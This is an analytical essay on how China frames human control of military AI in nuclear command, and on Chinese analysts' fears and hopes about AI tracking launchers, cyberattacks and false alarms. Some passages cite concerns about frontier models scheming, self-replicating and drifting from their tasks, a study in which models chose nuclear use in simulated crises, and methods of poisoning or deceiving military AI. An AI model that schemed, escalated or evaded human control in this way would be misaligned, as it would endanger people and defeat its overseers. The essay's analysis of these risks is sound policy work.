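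A year after Lima, the Chinese government returned to its 2021 language. The State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) calls it essential that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions". It adds the word "all" but drops the demand that people be able to suspend a system at any time, and it still doesn't define "relevant".

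The new wording on unauthorized actions covers a machine that fires without orders. In a nuclear crisis, the more likely danger is that faulty software leads the CMC to believe an attack is under way and the CMC orders a launch. The wording would not cover that launch, because the CMC would have authorized it.

The white paper does not repeat the Lima sentence in its passage on military AI or its account of nuclear policy, but it does not withdraw it there either. A joint statement with an American president who had since left office may have seemed out of place in a paper about China's own positions.

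The white paper's account of nuclear policy doesn't mention AI. It describes the command of nuclear forces as "highly centralized", so that units follow the CMC's orders exactly. It also lists improvements in early warning, command and control, and rapid response. AI could contribute to these improvements, and the white paper doesn't promise to exclude it from them.

In the passage on military AI, the government promises that China "does not and will not" engage in an AI arms race. In the same sentence, it commits to advancing China's "military intelligence", which appears to mean intelligentization, not spying. The promise therefore doesn't rule out a buildup of military AI, and the government doesn't say how to distinguish a buildup from an arms race.

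### Why did China stay out of the summit declarations?

China has also declined to endorse some of the more detailed international texts on military AI. At the first Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit, held in The Hague in 2023, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in endorsing a short "call to action". It did not endorse the longer *Blueprint for Action* from the Seoul summit in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed further principles on matters such as human responsibility, testing and clear chains of command, but China and the United States did not.

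Beijing's stated objection to agreements of this kind is about who makes the rules. In the 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office said the UN should play the "pivotal role" in governing new technologies. It rejected codes of conduct written by "certain country blocs" as a substitute for universal rules. The passage does not name REAIM, whose summits are open to a wide range of countries but take place outside the UN.

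This objection can't be the whole explanation, because China endorsed the 2023 text from the same series of summits. The contents had changed by 2024, when the Seoul text called for human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear weapons, which is close to the American formula. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a sentence limited to the decision itself. This suggests Beijing objected at least partly to the breadth of the nuclear clause, although the timing is the only evidence for that. Su and colleagues note that Pakistan endorsed the Seoul text, so having nuclear weapons did not by itself prevent a country from doing so.

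Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike such clauses for a different reason. According to Su and colleagues, officials from these governments worried that insisting on human control might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons look legitimate. The United States left the principle of human control out of the updated version of its 2023 declaration on military AI while seeking other countries' support. A narrow clause therefore does not always mean that a nuclear power resisted a wider one.

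### The summits of 2026

Between January and November 2026, Xi and Donald Trump held three substantial meetings, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. After the first, in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

According to the Chinese account of the talks, reported in Stan (2026), *'Always under human control'*, Xi told Trump at the White House on September 24 that the two sides could continue their dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. The two leaders did agree to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced that they would call the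 technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

A channel for AI incidents could be useful in a crisis. If an American drone strayed toward a Chinese base because its software had failed, American officials could use the channel to explain the failure before Chinese commanders assumed it was an attack. But a channel does not restrict what either military builds, and it helps only if the other side believes the explanation.

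The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries "should" guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The state news agency attributed these words to Xi alone. It did report a joint agreement on an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", but "strategic stability" here seems to describe relations in general, including trade and the fight against drugs, and not the nuclear balance.

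The official English wording of Xi's remark about AI repeats a phrase from the 2023 initiative, which used it as an instruction to developers. The phrase expresses a general principle that China had held for three years, and neither version mentions weapons. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the same day as Xi's remark, as Euronews reported in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

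The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI. He counted this among the major achievements of the trip, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither side has explained how it would work.

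Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways in the same interview. The first version covered any military decision, while the second barred only launching a "major military operation" without human involvement. If officers approved an air campaign and a drone then chose its own targets, that would violate the first version but not the second. Being "involved" is also weaker than being "in control", because an officer who only forwards a computer's recommendation is involved. Either version would cover a nuclear launch, but the two presidents had already affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

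Xi may have agreed to something like this in private, but Bessent had reason to present the trip as a success, and China's published account contains only the general principle. Until Beijing confirms more, Bessent's words are evidence of what one American official understood and, unlike the Lima sentence, cannot be counted as a Chinese commitment.

Russian President Vladimir Putin joined Xi and Trump in Shenzhen on the same day for the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. Their four-point text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". China and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council had already declared this in January 2022. The declaration also commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons,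 but it does not mention AI.

Trump had wanted to discuss reducing both the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, but the declaration promises talks only on risk and proliferation. This suits Beijing, which holds that the countries with the largest arsenals should make deep cuts first. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) that officials had low hopes of any major deal.

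The declaration does not prevent the three governments from adding AI to the agenda. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) names only Putin as having raised AI governance at the meeting. Xi called for ways to communicate in a crisis and prevent misjudgments, which could include those caused by a false warning from software. Xi and Trump are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

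### What does human control of the launch decision leave out?

Under the Lima promise, a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons but may rely on AI for everything before and after that decision. The table applies three official formulas to the six steps of a nuclear response. Its answers are interpretations, because no government has published such a list.

| Step | Lima sentence (2024) | China's wording on "relevant" weapons (2021, 2025) | American formula (2022) |
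|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
| Assessment | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
| Options | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered if critical to informing the decision |
| Decision | Covered | Unclear | Covered |
| Transmission | Not covered | Unclear | Covered if critical to executing the decision |
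| Delivery | Not covered | Covered if the weapon is "relevant" | Covered if critical to executing the decision |

China's wording on weapon systems is broader than the Lima sentence because it can also apply to conventional arms, such as drones and torpedoes. But most people would not call a radar, a satellite or a planning program a weapon, so unless Beijing defines the term unusually widely, its wording doesn't cover the software used to warn leaders of an attack. The American formula covers that software, but Washington has plenty of room to decide which parts count as "critical."

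A false alarm in 1983 shows why the early steps matter. A partly automated Soviet warning system malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a fault. He worked in warning and had no authority to launch anything. A country could replace everyone in his position with software and still keep the promise made in Lima, as long as a leader gave the final order.

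Even for the decision itself, "human control" can mean several things. Specialists distinguish between a human "in the loop", who must approve an action before the machine takes it, and a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine and can stop it. Su and colleagues point out that each country has its own understanding of "human control" and might equate it with either arrangement. Neither Lima readout defines the term, though most people would expect a nuclear launch to require human approval.

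A future leadership could also decide in advance, by ordering a system to launch if sensors detected nuclear explosions and headquarters stopped responding. Beijing could argue that a person had made the decision, perhaps months earlier. Critics would reply that nobody had based the decision on what was actually happening. China's emphasis on exact obedience to CMC orders makes such a system seem unlikely, but it would be hard to show that the wording of the Lima sentence forbids it.

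UN discussions of autonomous weapons have described human control more fully. According to a 2024 UN summary that Su and colleagues cite, operators need enough information about the weapon and the situation to comply with international law. They must also be able to use their own judgment, change the mission and switch the system off. In nuclear command, the information requirement would be the hardest to meet because a leader would have little time to check a warning. Applying these standards to nuclear weapons remains contentious, and the states involved have mostly left the details to each country.

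### Is the vagueness deliberate?

One explanation is that Beijing wants to remain free to use AI in early warning and rapid response. China gives up little by limiting its promise to the launch decision, since Party leaders who centralize command so tightly don't want a machine to make that decision. They can make the promise sincerely and still be free to use AI for everything else. If Beijing did decline to endorse the Seoul text because of its nuclear clause, that would fit this explanation well.

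The other explanation is caution about verification. Satellite images cannot reveal software, so inspectors checking a promise about warning systems would need access to some of the most secret parts of China's nuclear forces. What they learned could help an enemy blind those systems, which is a greater danger for a country with a smaller arsenal. China would also have no way of knowing whether the United States was keeping the same promise. In its 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office insisted that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and take account of each country's security, and it regarded openness about "intentions and policies" as the most useful.

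The second explanation accounts for China's reluctance to accept inspections or a detailed treaty, but it explains less well why China has made no broader declaration. China has promised no first use for six decades, although nobody can verify that promise, and its white paper treats such declarations as valuable. China could likewise declare that people will always confirm a missile warning before it reaches the CMC. Its silence therefore more likely reflects a wish to keep its options open, at least for now.

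The evidence for that is still limited, because vagueness is common among nuclear powers. Su and colleagues find that states generally have yet to define which actions must stay under human control, and that Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had expressed no clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Chinese diplomats may also be unable to offer more, because the foreign ministry published the 2021 and 2023 texts, while the CMC controls the systems in question and may not have settled the matter itself.

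Experts outside government have tried to be more specific. The September 2026 Brookings article *Advancing human control of military AI* gives an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. Its proposals commit neither government. The Chinese contribution suggests that specialists from the two countries can discuss limits in public, but it is not evidence that Beijing would accept them.

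Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear powers start by identifying which features of AI systems they find destabilizing, and then go through the functions of nuclear command one at a time. This would let governments discuss, without revealing how their sensors work, whether a person must confirm every missile warning. The researchers also propose a study through the UN's disarmament bodies, which would at least address China's objection to rules written by blocs of countries.

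## Why do many Chinese analysts fear that AI endangers China's deterrent?

In its November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government listed military AI among the technologies upsetting the balance between strategic attack and defense (Jiang 2025, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*). Chinese researchers have gone into far more detail, and most of their fears concern China's ability to retaliate. American AI might find China's missiles, help destroy them, cut them off from Beijing or give their commanders less time to decide. Some analysts also worry that AI will make mistakes, whichever country owns it. Other Chinese experts have disputed several of these arguments.

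### How much damage would AI have to do?

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy made an early and detailed case for concern in August 2018. The center's English listing, *Uncertainties* (2020), starts from the view that AI was still "weak", meaning that a program could do only one kind of task, so their argument doesn't depend on superhuman machines.

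Chen and Zhu begin with second-strike capability, which deters an attack only if the opponent believes retaliation would follow. They argue that AI need not destroy the basis of deterrence between great powers, because "it is enough to weaken the credibility of nuclear strikes and retaliation" (translated in Su and Yuan, 2023, *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*).

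In Saalman's summary of the argument, AI makes reconnaissance more powerful, so China and Russia worry that the United States will learn to track and target their mobile launchers. If uncrewed weapons can also approach unseen and get through defenses, an attack becomes less risky and more likely to succeed. Leaders who doubt that their weapons would survive have very little time to decide in a crisis and face more pressure to strike first. Alternatively, they build more dangerous weapons to make up for the lost deterrence. The resulting arms race may push countries into deploying unsafe AI, which makes a crisis even more dangerous.

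Chen and Zhu thought a defender could protect its forces by attacking the enemy's sensors, using AI to fool the enemy's AI, misleading the enemy about where those forces are, or strengthening its silos. But these measures can look threatening to the other side, so they might themselves cause misjudgment and accidental escalation. Chen and Zhu wrote that countries could end up having to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

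Simple arithmetic shows why weakening retaliation might be enough. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and an attacker destroys every launcher it finds. Suppose also that the attacker's chance of finding one launcher doesn't depend on whether it finds the others.

| Chance of finding each launcher | Launchers expected to survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
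| 50% | 50 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |

As the attacker's chance of finding each launcher rises from 50 to 95 percent, the number of warheads the defender can expect to retaliate with falls from 50 to 5. Even at 95 percent, the attacker has a 99.4 percent chance of facing at least one surviving warhead. Beijing can therefore see its deterrent as dangerously weak even when it is strong enough to stop Washington from attacking.

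An attacker would also have to trust the estimate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani imagined telling the president that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with "100% certainty", and asked whether the president would accept that claim. If the system were wrong about one launcher, China could use it to destroy an American city.

In Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, a Chinese arms control specialist writes that missile defense alarms Chinese security experts more than any other American program. AI and missile defense would make each other more useful, because AI could help the United States find and destroy more launchers, and interceptors could stop the remaining missiles.

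Chen and Zhu's argument is least convincing, at least for China, when it moves from a country doubting that its weapons would survive to that country striking first. Beijing could not disarm the United States, which has about 3,700 warheads, so striking first would not save China from retaliation. Such doubts give it better reasons to build more weapons, hide them more carefully or launch on warning. The country with the better sensors would be more tempted to strike first, because it might hope to limit the damage to itself.

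A country that leads in AI could also gain more power to threaten others. In *Intelligent Weapons* (2020), Huang Zhong, a lecturer at Guangdong University of Foreign Studies, expected such countries to be readier to use strategic nuclear weapons or threaten to do so. Huang also thought a country losing an AI-driven war might be tempted to use smaller, tactical nuclear weapons to regain the initiative in one area. Huang therefore saw a danger of nuclear use even if no country could carry out a disarming strike.

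### Can AI find mobile missiles?

For years China protected its small arsenal partly by keeping its size secret. An attacker that didn't know how many missiles China had could not be sure of destroying them all. A Chinese specialist writing for Brookings explains that secrecy was no longer enough once American detection improved, so China put more missiles on trucks and submarines. Many Chinese analysts fear that AI will keep mobility from protecting these missiles too.

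In *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, the Shanghai researchers Ding and Jiang (2025) describe how the United States might use AI to find China's nuclear forces. Satellites, drones and ground sensors collect more data than people could examine. Software identifies silos, launchers and nuclear facilities in that data and learns to detect unusual activity around them. By combining many observations, it could help predict where launchers will go, track them and provide coordinates for an attack. Ding and Jiang warn that this would expose China's missile bases and submarines and weaken its second-strike capability.

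A single sighting of a launcher would be of limited use to an attacker. If the launcher drove away at 40 kilometers an hour just after a satellite photographed it, it could be up to 20 kilometers away when an intercontinental missile arrived half an hour later. It could then be anywhere in a circle of more than 1,200 square kilometers. Roads and terrain would rule out most of that area, but the attacker would still need to keep watching, predict the route or use a weapon that was already close by.

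Ding and Jiang cite several pieces of evidence that the United States is working on the problem. In 2017, researchers at the University of Missouri trained software to recognize suspected Chinese air-defense missile sites in satellite images. This shows that AI can search a large area for a known kind of site, but a truck that hides and moves is much harder to find. In 2018, Reuters reported on a secret Pentagon program that used AI to look for hidden nuclear missiles. In 2021, the *Times* of London described Pentagon experiments in using AI to predict an enemy's moves, which Ding and Jiang say covered submarines and missiles that might carry nuclear warheads.

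They also write that American stealth drones can secretly drop sensors, and that software turns the sensors' data into maps of missile bases and patrol patterns. Their source is a 2015 article by two American scholars, which predates most of today's AI methods. The specialist writing for Brookings is more cautious and says only that the United States is "attempting" to monitor mobile missiles from space.

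This evidence shows that Washington has spent years trying to find mobile missiles, but not that American forces can follow China's launchers continuously or find enough of them at once for a disarming attack. A successful system would be secret, so the lack of public proof is only modestly reassuring. AI has also improved greatly since 2018, but it still depends on sensors that have to detect the launcher.

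Some Chinese experts have long thought the danger exaggerated. Su and Yuan quote one who accepted that AI could in theory improve reconnaissance against nuclear weapons, but thought it was "not so simple" in practice. Another pointed to limited data and the difficulty of analyzing it, and expected enough weapons to survive a first strike and get through missile defenses for the foreseeable future. Both judgments date from 2023 or earlier. Progress in AI has weakened the objection about analysis more than the one about data, because better software can't find a launcher that no sensor recorded.

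### Is the sea still a safe place to hide?

Submarines raise the same question. China has only six that carry ballistic missiles, so losing one would remove a sixth of its sea-based force. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (Jamestown Foundation, 2025) reports that an expert at Beijing's University of International Relations discussed the submarines' survival in December 2024, and was concerned that China has fewer of them than other nuclear powers and that they perform worse.

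Chinese analysts imagine large numbers of cheap underwater drones waiting at narrow passages that submarines have to pass through. AI would help the drones tell a submarine's sound from others and follow it. They could report its position, keep it out of certain waters or attack it. China could use the same method against American submarines, so analysts write about it out of military interest as well as fear.

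In 2020, critics writing in the *Journal of International Studies* replied that nobody could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the sea. A rough calculation supports them. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometers. Even if each drone could detect a submarine 10 kilometers away, which is optimistic for a small craft, monitoring all of it at once would take about 11,000 drones. They would also need power, repairs and a way to report what they detected.

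However, the critics' argument applies more to searching the open sea than to watching narrow passages. Forces that detect a submarine near its base don't have to search everywhere, provided they can keep up with it. The specialist writing for Brookings says American forces have also strengthened their other means of detecting submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific. AI could make those older methods more effective even if underwater drones prove disappointing.

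China still pursues a sea-based deterrent. Stanciuc reports that it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026. Because China also has missiles in silos and on trucks, an enemy would have to search for them in several different ways at once.

### Could drones destroy nuclear weapons without a nuclear attack?

Chinese experts feared conventional attacks on China's nuclear forces well before they began writing about AI. In March 2018 Zhang Yan, a scholar at China's National Defense University, argued that precise long-range conventional weapons could threaten a country's nuclear weapons. *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) observed that both China and Russia saw advanced American conventional weapons as a threat to their deterrents. It added that the radars and satellites that nuclear forces need for warning and communications were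 quite vulnerable to such weapons.

A conventional attack would be especially awkward for China because the attacker could destroy Chinese nuclear weapons without using any of its own. China would have to decide whether to break its promise of no first use while it still had weapons to launch. It might also mistake an attack aimed at its conventional missiles for the start of a nuclear war, because some of its launchers can carry either kind of warhead.

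In July 2021 an opinion piece in the *PLA Daily* described how AI could make this easier. A swarm of drones could share information, get through several layers of air defense and attack from many directions. It could target missile launchers, command networks and the early-warning systems that make retaliation possible. According to China Brief, the writer called the result "unilaterally assured destruction". Only one side would be able to destroy the other, whereas in the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction neither side could escape retaliation.

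The critics in the *Journal of International Studies* also raised strong objections to the fear that small drones could disarm China. They argued that a drone with a conventional payload does little damage to a reinforced silo. Drones also have a shorter range than ballistic missiles and would have trouble hunting launchers in mountain caves and other remote places.

Drones that cannot break open a silo might still damage a radar, an antenna or a launcher in the open. An attack on those targets could delay warning or interrupt orders without destroying many warheads. Swarms are therefore a more plausible threat to China's command system than to its silos, though the drones would still have to reach their targets in sufficient numbers.

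### Why do cyberattacks worry them so much?

An attacker who can disable the command system might not need to find any missiles. China Brief describes a feared attack in which AI agents search a network for weaknesses, including ones its operators don't know about, and choose how to exploit them. Malicious software then rewrites its own code to avoid detection. Once inside, it could disrupt warning systems or stop an order from reaching the launchers.

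In October 2021, analysts from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that such attacks could "paralyze" nuclear weapon systems so quickly that leaders would feel pressure to use their weapons. Officials would have little time to detect the attack, issue a warning and work out who was responsible. The analysts thought the pressure would be worse for a country that launches on warning, which would have to decide within minutes whether a radar had stopped working because of a breakdown, a hack or an imminent missile strike.

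American and Chinese experts in a joint security dialogue share this concern. They said in September 2026 that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). A third country or terrorist group could also exploit that confusion to set the two against each other.

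Chinese writers have American precedents in mind. One 2020 analysis cited efforts under George W. Bush and Barack Obama to sabotage North Korea's nuclear weapons program through cyberattacks. Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University and wrote the 2025 article with Ding, connects the fear to "left-of-launch" operations, in which the United States aims to disable an enemy's missiles before they take off. In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking China's national timekeeping center since 2022.

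These cases show why Beijing might suspect the United States if something failed, though none shows that AI can get into a Chinese nuclear network. Jiang names satellites and their ground stations as possible ways in. Even a well-guarded command post depends on links to the outside.

AI can also help defenders find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before an enemy attacks. Some Chinese authors therefore expect a continuing race between attack and defense, without a lasting advantage for either. Writers in the Chinese *Journal of Intelligence* recommended backup networks, defenses designed for each system and a layout that is hard for outsiders to map. These measures could preserve China's ability to retaliate, but they would do less to reassure leaders who see a fault during a crisis and can't tell what caused it.

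### What would change if Americans decided in 90 seconds?

What the 90-second estimate from the Academy of Military Science would mean for China depends on which part of the American process gets faster.

AI could reduce the time China has to act before an American missile launch, but not the missile's flight time. Even if the United States launched an intercontinental missile after 90 seconds of deliberation, China would still have roughly half an hour to detect it and respond. But American forces that needed only seconds to turn a sighting into an attack order might strike a mobile launcher before it moved, and Chinese leaders would have less opportunity to notice preparations or try to negotiate an end to the crisis.

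Ding and Jiang cite a 2020 aviation magazine article about a team at Carnegie Mellon University that used AI, satellites and existing networks to cut decision time from about 20 minutes to 20 seconds. They are discussing the pace of modern battle in general, not how long a president would take to order a nuclear launch, so this figure and the 90-second estimate do not support each other.

More persuasively, Ding and Jiang expect that at such speed, commanders under pressure will in practice hand over part of the decision to a machine, because it can process the information faster and seems calmer. They expect this even though they acknowledge that Washington has promised to keep people in control. They cite Lavender, an AI system that Israel used to select suspected targets in Gaza. Its operators described doing little more than approving the targets it selected.

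The evidence from Lavender concerns many decisions to bomb individuals, and a nuclear launch would get far more attention from senior leaders. Still, a person with 90 seconds can't recheck radar data or call other officials to test an unexpected conclusion. The danger comes from leaders acting as soon as the AI finishes its analysis. If they used the time saved to think, the effect could be the opposite of what Ding and Jiang fear.

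Jiang reports that some Chinese experts see China's no-first-use policy as a partial answer. A country that plans to retaliate after an attack doesn't need to match its opponent's speed and can run a simpler command system. Jiang states that this works only while enough weapons would survive the attack. The policy also helps less if China comes to rely on launch on warning.

### False voices and poisoned data

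An enemy might also use China's own information against it. In October 2021, a Chinese journal on information security warned about deepfakes, or forged recordings of leaders, which also worry Shanahan. If another country's intelligence service found one and believed it, analysts might report an imminent attack even though every radar was working properly.

Data poisoning targets the software instead. AI learns from examples, so an opponent who can influence those examples may be able to make it learn a false pattern. The *PLA Daily* piece from July 2021 described adversaries who show or hide information according to how an AI model weighs it. For instance, an enemy might let satellites see the same vehicles beside its missile launchers for years, until the software treated them as a sign of a launcher. In a war, the enemy could send the vehicles elsewhere and move the missiles without them.

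One Chinese author in Su and Yuan's collection adds that the results of AI-based warning are hard to check against reality. Another expects false alarms to become harder for people to stop. Ding and Jiang warn that forged radar signals and misleading sensor data could even cause a system to launch an unnecessary nuclear attack. Such an attack would require a country to let software launch weapons.

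Such weaknesses would also help China hide. An American program that mistakes decoys for launchers is less of a threat to the real launchers, which is why Chen and Zhu recommended deception. Analysts therefore can't assume that AI will be almost impossible to fool when it hunts missiles but easy to fool when it warns of an attack. The most dangerous system may be one that its owners trust even though it is often wrong. If China's decoys led American leaders to believe they had found every missile, those leaders might attack even though the decoys had protected some of the missiles.

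### American AI and Chinese AI

Chinese analysts who warn that AI threatens nuclear stability may mean American AI or China's own, and the two concerns can lead to very different policies.

Fear that American military AI will succeed gives China reasons to develop its own faster. If American software gets better at finding China's launchers, China can use AI to improve camouflage, defend its networks and guide missiles around defenses. Ding and Jiang call for better chips, algorithms and data storage, and for stronger warning and command systems. They present China's newer mobile and hypersonic missiles as part of its response to American pressure. Their article thus supports a buildup, even though it is about the dangers of military AI.

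Some Chinese analysts fear China's own AI, which is a reason to slow down. In 2025 Lu Chuanying, a former head of a Chinese research center on cyberspace governance, warned about opaque AI in nuclear control systems. According to Saalman's summary, leaders might not understand how the system had reached its conclusion, and could doubt it just when they needed to act. A faster system would not solve that problem. Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, similarly argued in April 2025 that putting AI into nuclear command systems would increase the risk of escalation.

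Jiang also worries about the latest AI models, citing their opaque reasoning, scheming, self-replication and the tendency of AI agents to drift from their original task. He points to a King's College London study in which advanced models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. The result is a good reason not to let such a model choose a response. It is much weaker evidence about software that only sorts radar signals, and it doesn't show how often a human leader would follow the model's advice.

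Errors in American AI would endanger China too, and China could not correct them by improving its own systems. Ding and Jiang discuss this possibility at length. They argue that American nuclear software would have little relevant training data and might misread a conventional attack as a nuclear one. They also suspect that its developers would build the hostility between the two countries into it, though they give no example of a system where this has happened. This fear is a stronger reason for shared limits than for racing ahead or holding back alone.

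Jiang proposes that the two governments promise not to attack or poison AI systems within each other's nuclear command networks. He also wants them to explore a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, starting with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait. Neither proposal would stop the United States from using AI to look for China's missiles, so they would do little to reassure an analyst who worries mainly about tracking.

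The same person can hold all of these fears. Ding and Jiang want China to strengthen its military AI, but they also want human operators to verify every critical decision in nuclear weapon systems, and they suggest that China encourage nuclear powers to give up launch on warning. Stronger military AI and human verification are easy to reconcile when AI is checking a network for intruders or planning a decoy, but harder in early warning, where China might adopt AI to keep up with the United States and then have only minutes to find out whether the AI had made a mistake.

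## Why do other Chinese analysts expect AI to make nuclear forces safer or stronger?

Some Chinese writers who welcome AI in nuclear affairs expect it to make nuclear war less likely, because leaders will make fewer mistakes about what the other side is doing. Others expect it to make China stronger, with missiles that are harder to stop and commanders who act faster than their opponents. These hopes can conflict. For example, if China learned to track every American submarine, it would gain an enormous advantage, but Washington would fear for its ability to retaliate, and any crisis would become more dangerous.

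### Fewer false alarms

Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University argued in a 2022 article on military AI and global strategic stability that AI could make nuclear forces safer. According to Saalman's summary, Zhang expected AI to make early warning more reliable and so make misjudgment less likely. Zhang also expected it to help countries review nuclear arsenals, and to improve NC3 and the autonomous platforms that might one day deliver nuclear weapons.

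According to China Brief, Chinese scholars wrote in the *Journal of Intelligence* in 2021 that AI could help commanders who receive more information about an enemy than they can absorb. Software could screen the data as it arrives and separate real warnings from false ones, which would give leaders more time to decide. Han Hongtao wrote in *National Defence Technology* in 2022 that machine learning could compare different kinds of intelligence and so recognize a nuclear attack "more quickly and reliably" (Su and Yuan's translation).

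Suppose a satellite detects the heat of a rocket over the western United States. A program could check within seconds whether radar shows a matching track, whether anyone has announced a space launch, and whether American bombers and submarines are behaving unusually. If nothing else suggests an attack, the launch is more likely to be harmless. Stanislav Petrov reasoned in a similar way in 1983, when he doubted that a real American attack would begin with only five missiles.

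To estimate roughly how much this could achieve, suppose the chance of a real nuclear attack in any year is one in 1,000 and the warning system would always detect it.

| False alarms | Chance that a given alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One a year | 0.1% |
| One every 10 years | 1% |
| One every 100 years | 9% |

A hundredfold improvement would eliminate almost all false alarms. But about ten in eleven remaining alarms would still be false, and leaders who knew how good the system was might be more willing to believe them. If false alarms became ten times rarer but leaders became twenty times as likely to launch in response to one, the risk of a mistaken launch would double.

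The benefit also depends on how China plans to retaliate. If its leaders intend to wait until warheads have exploded, a false alarm is unlikely to trigger retaliation, because no explosion would follow. Accurate warning matters much more to a country that launches on warning, but it could also persuade leaders that launching on warning is safe enough. In that case, software that reduced false alarms might still increase the risk of nuclear war.

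### When do better sensors reassure?

AI might also reduce mistrust before a crisis begins. Although Chen and Zhu of Tsinghua feared for China's second strike, they wrote in 2018 that better reconnaissance could give more credible information to leaders who struggle to guess each other's intentions. For instance, Beijing would be less likely to mistake an American bomber exercise for the start of an attack if it could see that other American forces were following their normal routines.

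However, a satellite image showing that a missile launcher is still in its garrison also shows an attacker where to aim. A country can accept such scrutiny if it could retaliate no matter what the other side knew. The United States is much closer to that position than China, with about six times as many warheads and 14 ballistic missile submarines to China's six. This gap supports the conclusion, convenient for Chinese authors, that the same improvement in AI could calm a crisis if China had it and make one worse if the United States had it.

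Detecting an attack and finding mobile launchers also call for different sensors. A satellite that picks up the heat of a launch can detect that an attack has begun, but it can't find a launcher hidden in a tunnel. Cameras and radars that watch roads are much more useful for finding launchers. Chinese optimists don't always separate these tasks. In 2020, Wu Xiaolong and two colleagues wrote in the *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* that AI could identify nuclear attacks faster and also predict where an enemy might deploy its nuclear weapons. Other Chinese analysts fear the United States having the second ability.

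The optimists mainly argue that nuclear forces will remain survivable. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), of China Foreign Affairs University and Peking University, make this argument in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Technology on the Forms of War*. They expect AI to make individual weapons more capable, uncrewed weapons cheaper and decisions faster, and to let forces fight as networks with no single center to destroy. They think these changes strengthen conventional deterrence between great powers and leave nuclear deterrence unchanged, so AI helps to preserve a fragile balance.

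If they are right, AI could reduce nuclear danger indirectly by making great powers less likely to start a conventional war that might turn nuclear. But this works only while the two sides improve at a similar pace. If one fell far behind, it might resort to tactical nuclear weapons, as Huang feared. The argument also assumes that conventional weapons pose little threat to nuclear ones. Han disagreed, warning that AI would help conventional precision weapons destroy a nuclear force's command posts and communications.

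### Could AI help verify arms control?

Zhang Dongdong thought that more efficient reviews of nuclear arsenals would help arms control agreements constrain all parties more strongly. Chen and Zhu also thought AI could help supervise and verify nuclear facilities during disarmament.

Software could compare daily satellite images of every known missile base and report any new road, fence or excavation, so analysts would examine only the sites that had changed. Because cheating would be harder to hide, governments might be more willing to accept limits. Beijing might also prefer monitoring from space to admitting foreign inspectors to its bases.

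Analysts can count silos in satellite images, but they cannot count the warheads inside storage bunkers, where China keeps most of its own. A detailed daily record of every missile base would also help an attacker, so a country with a small arsenal has reason to resist it. Verification may be the least controversial use of AI in this field, but most importantly, it requires an agreement to verify, and for now China has little to apply it to. China has never accepted a limit on the number of its nuclear weapons, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, has expired.

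### An advantage for China

Other writers are more interested in how AI could help win a war. The *Journal of Intelligence* scholars expected AI to screen warning data and give commanders options for responding to nuclear and non-nuclear threats. Chinese interest in such tools comes partly from American projects. One text in Su and Yuan's collection describes Deep Green, a US military program. Its software would predict an enemy's next moves and produce several plans, and the commander would choose the best "without having to care about the specific details of each plan". Another Chinese author hoped that a command system could simulate both sides' forces and assign a probability to every possible outcome.

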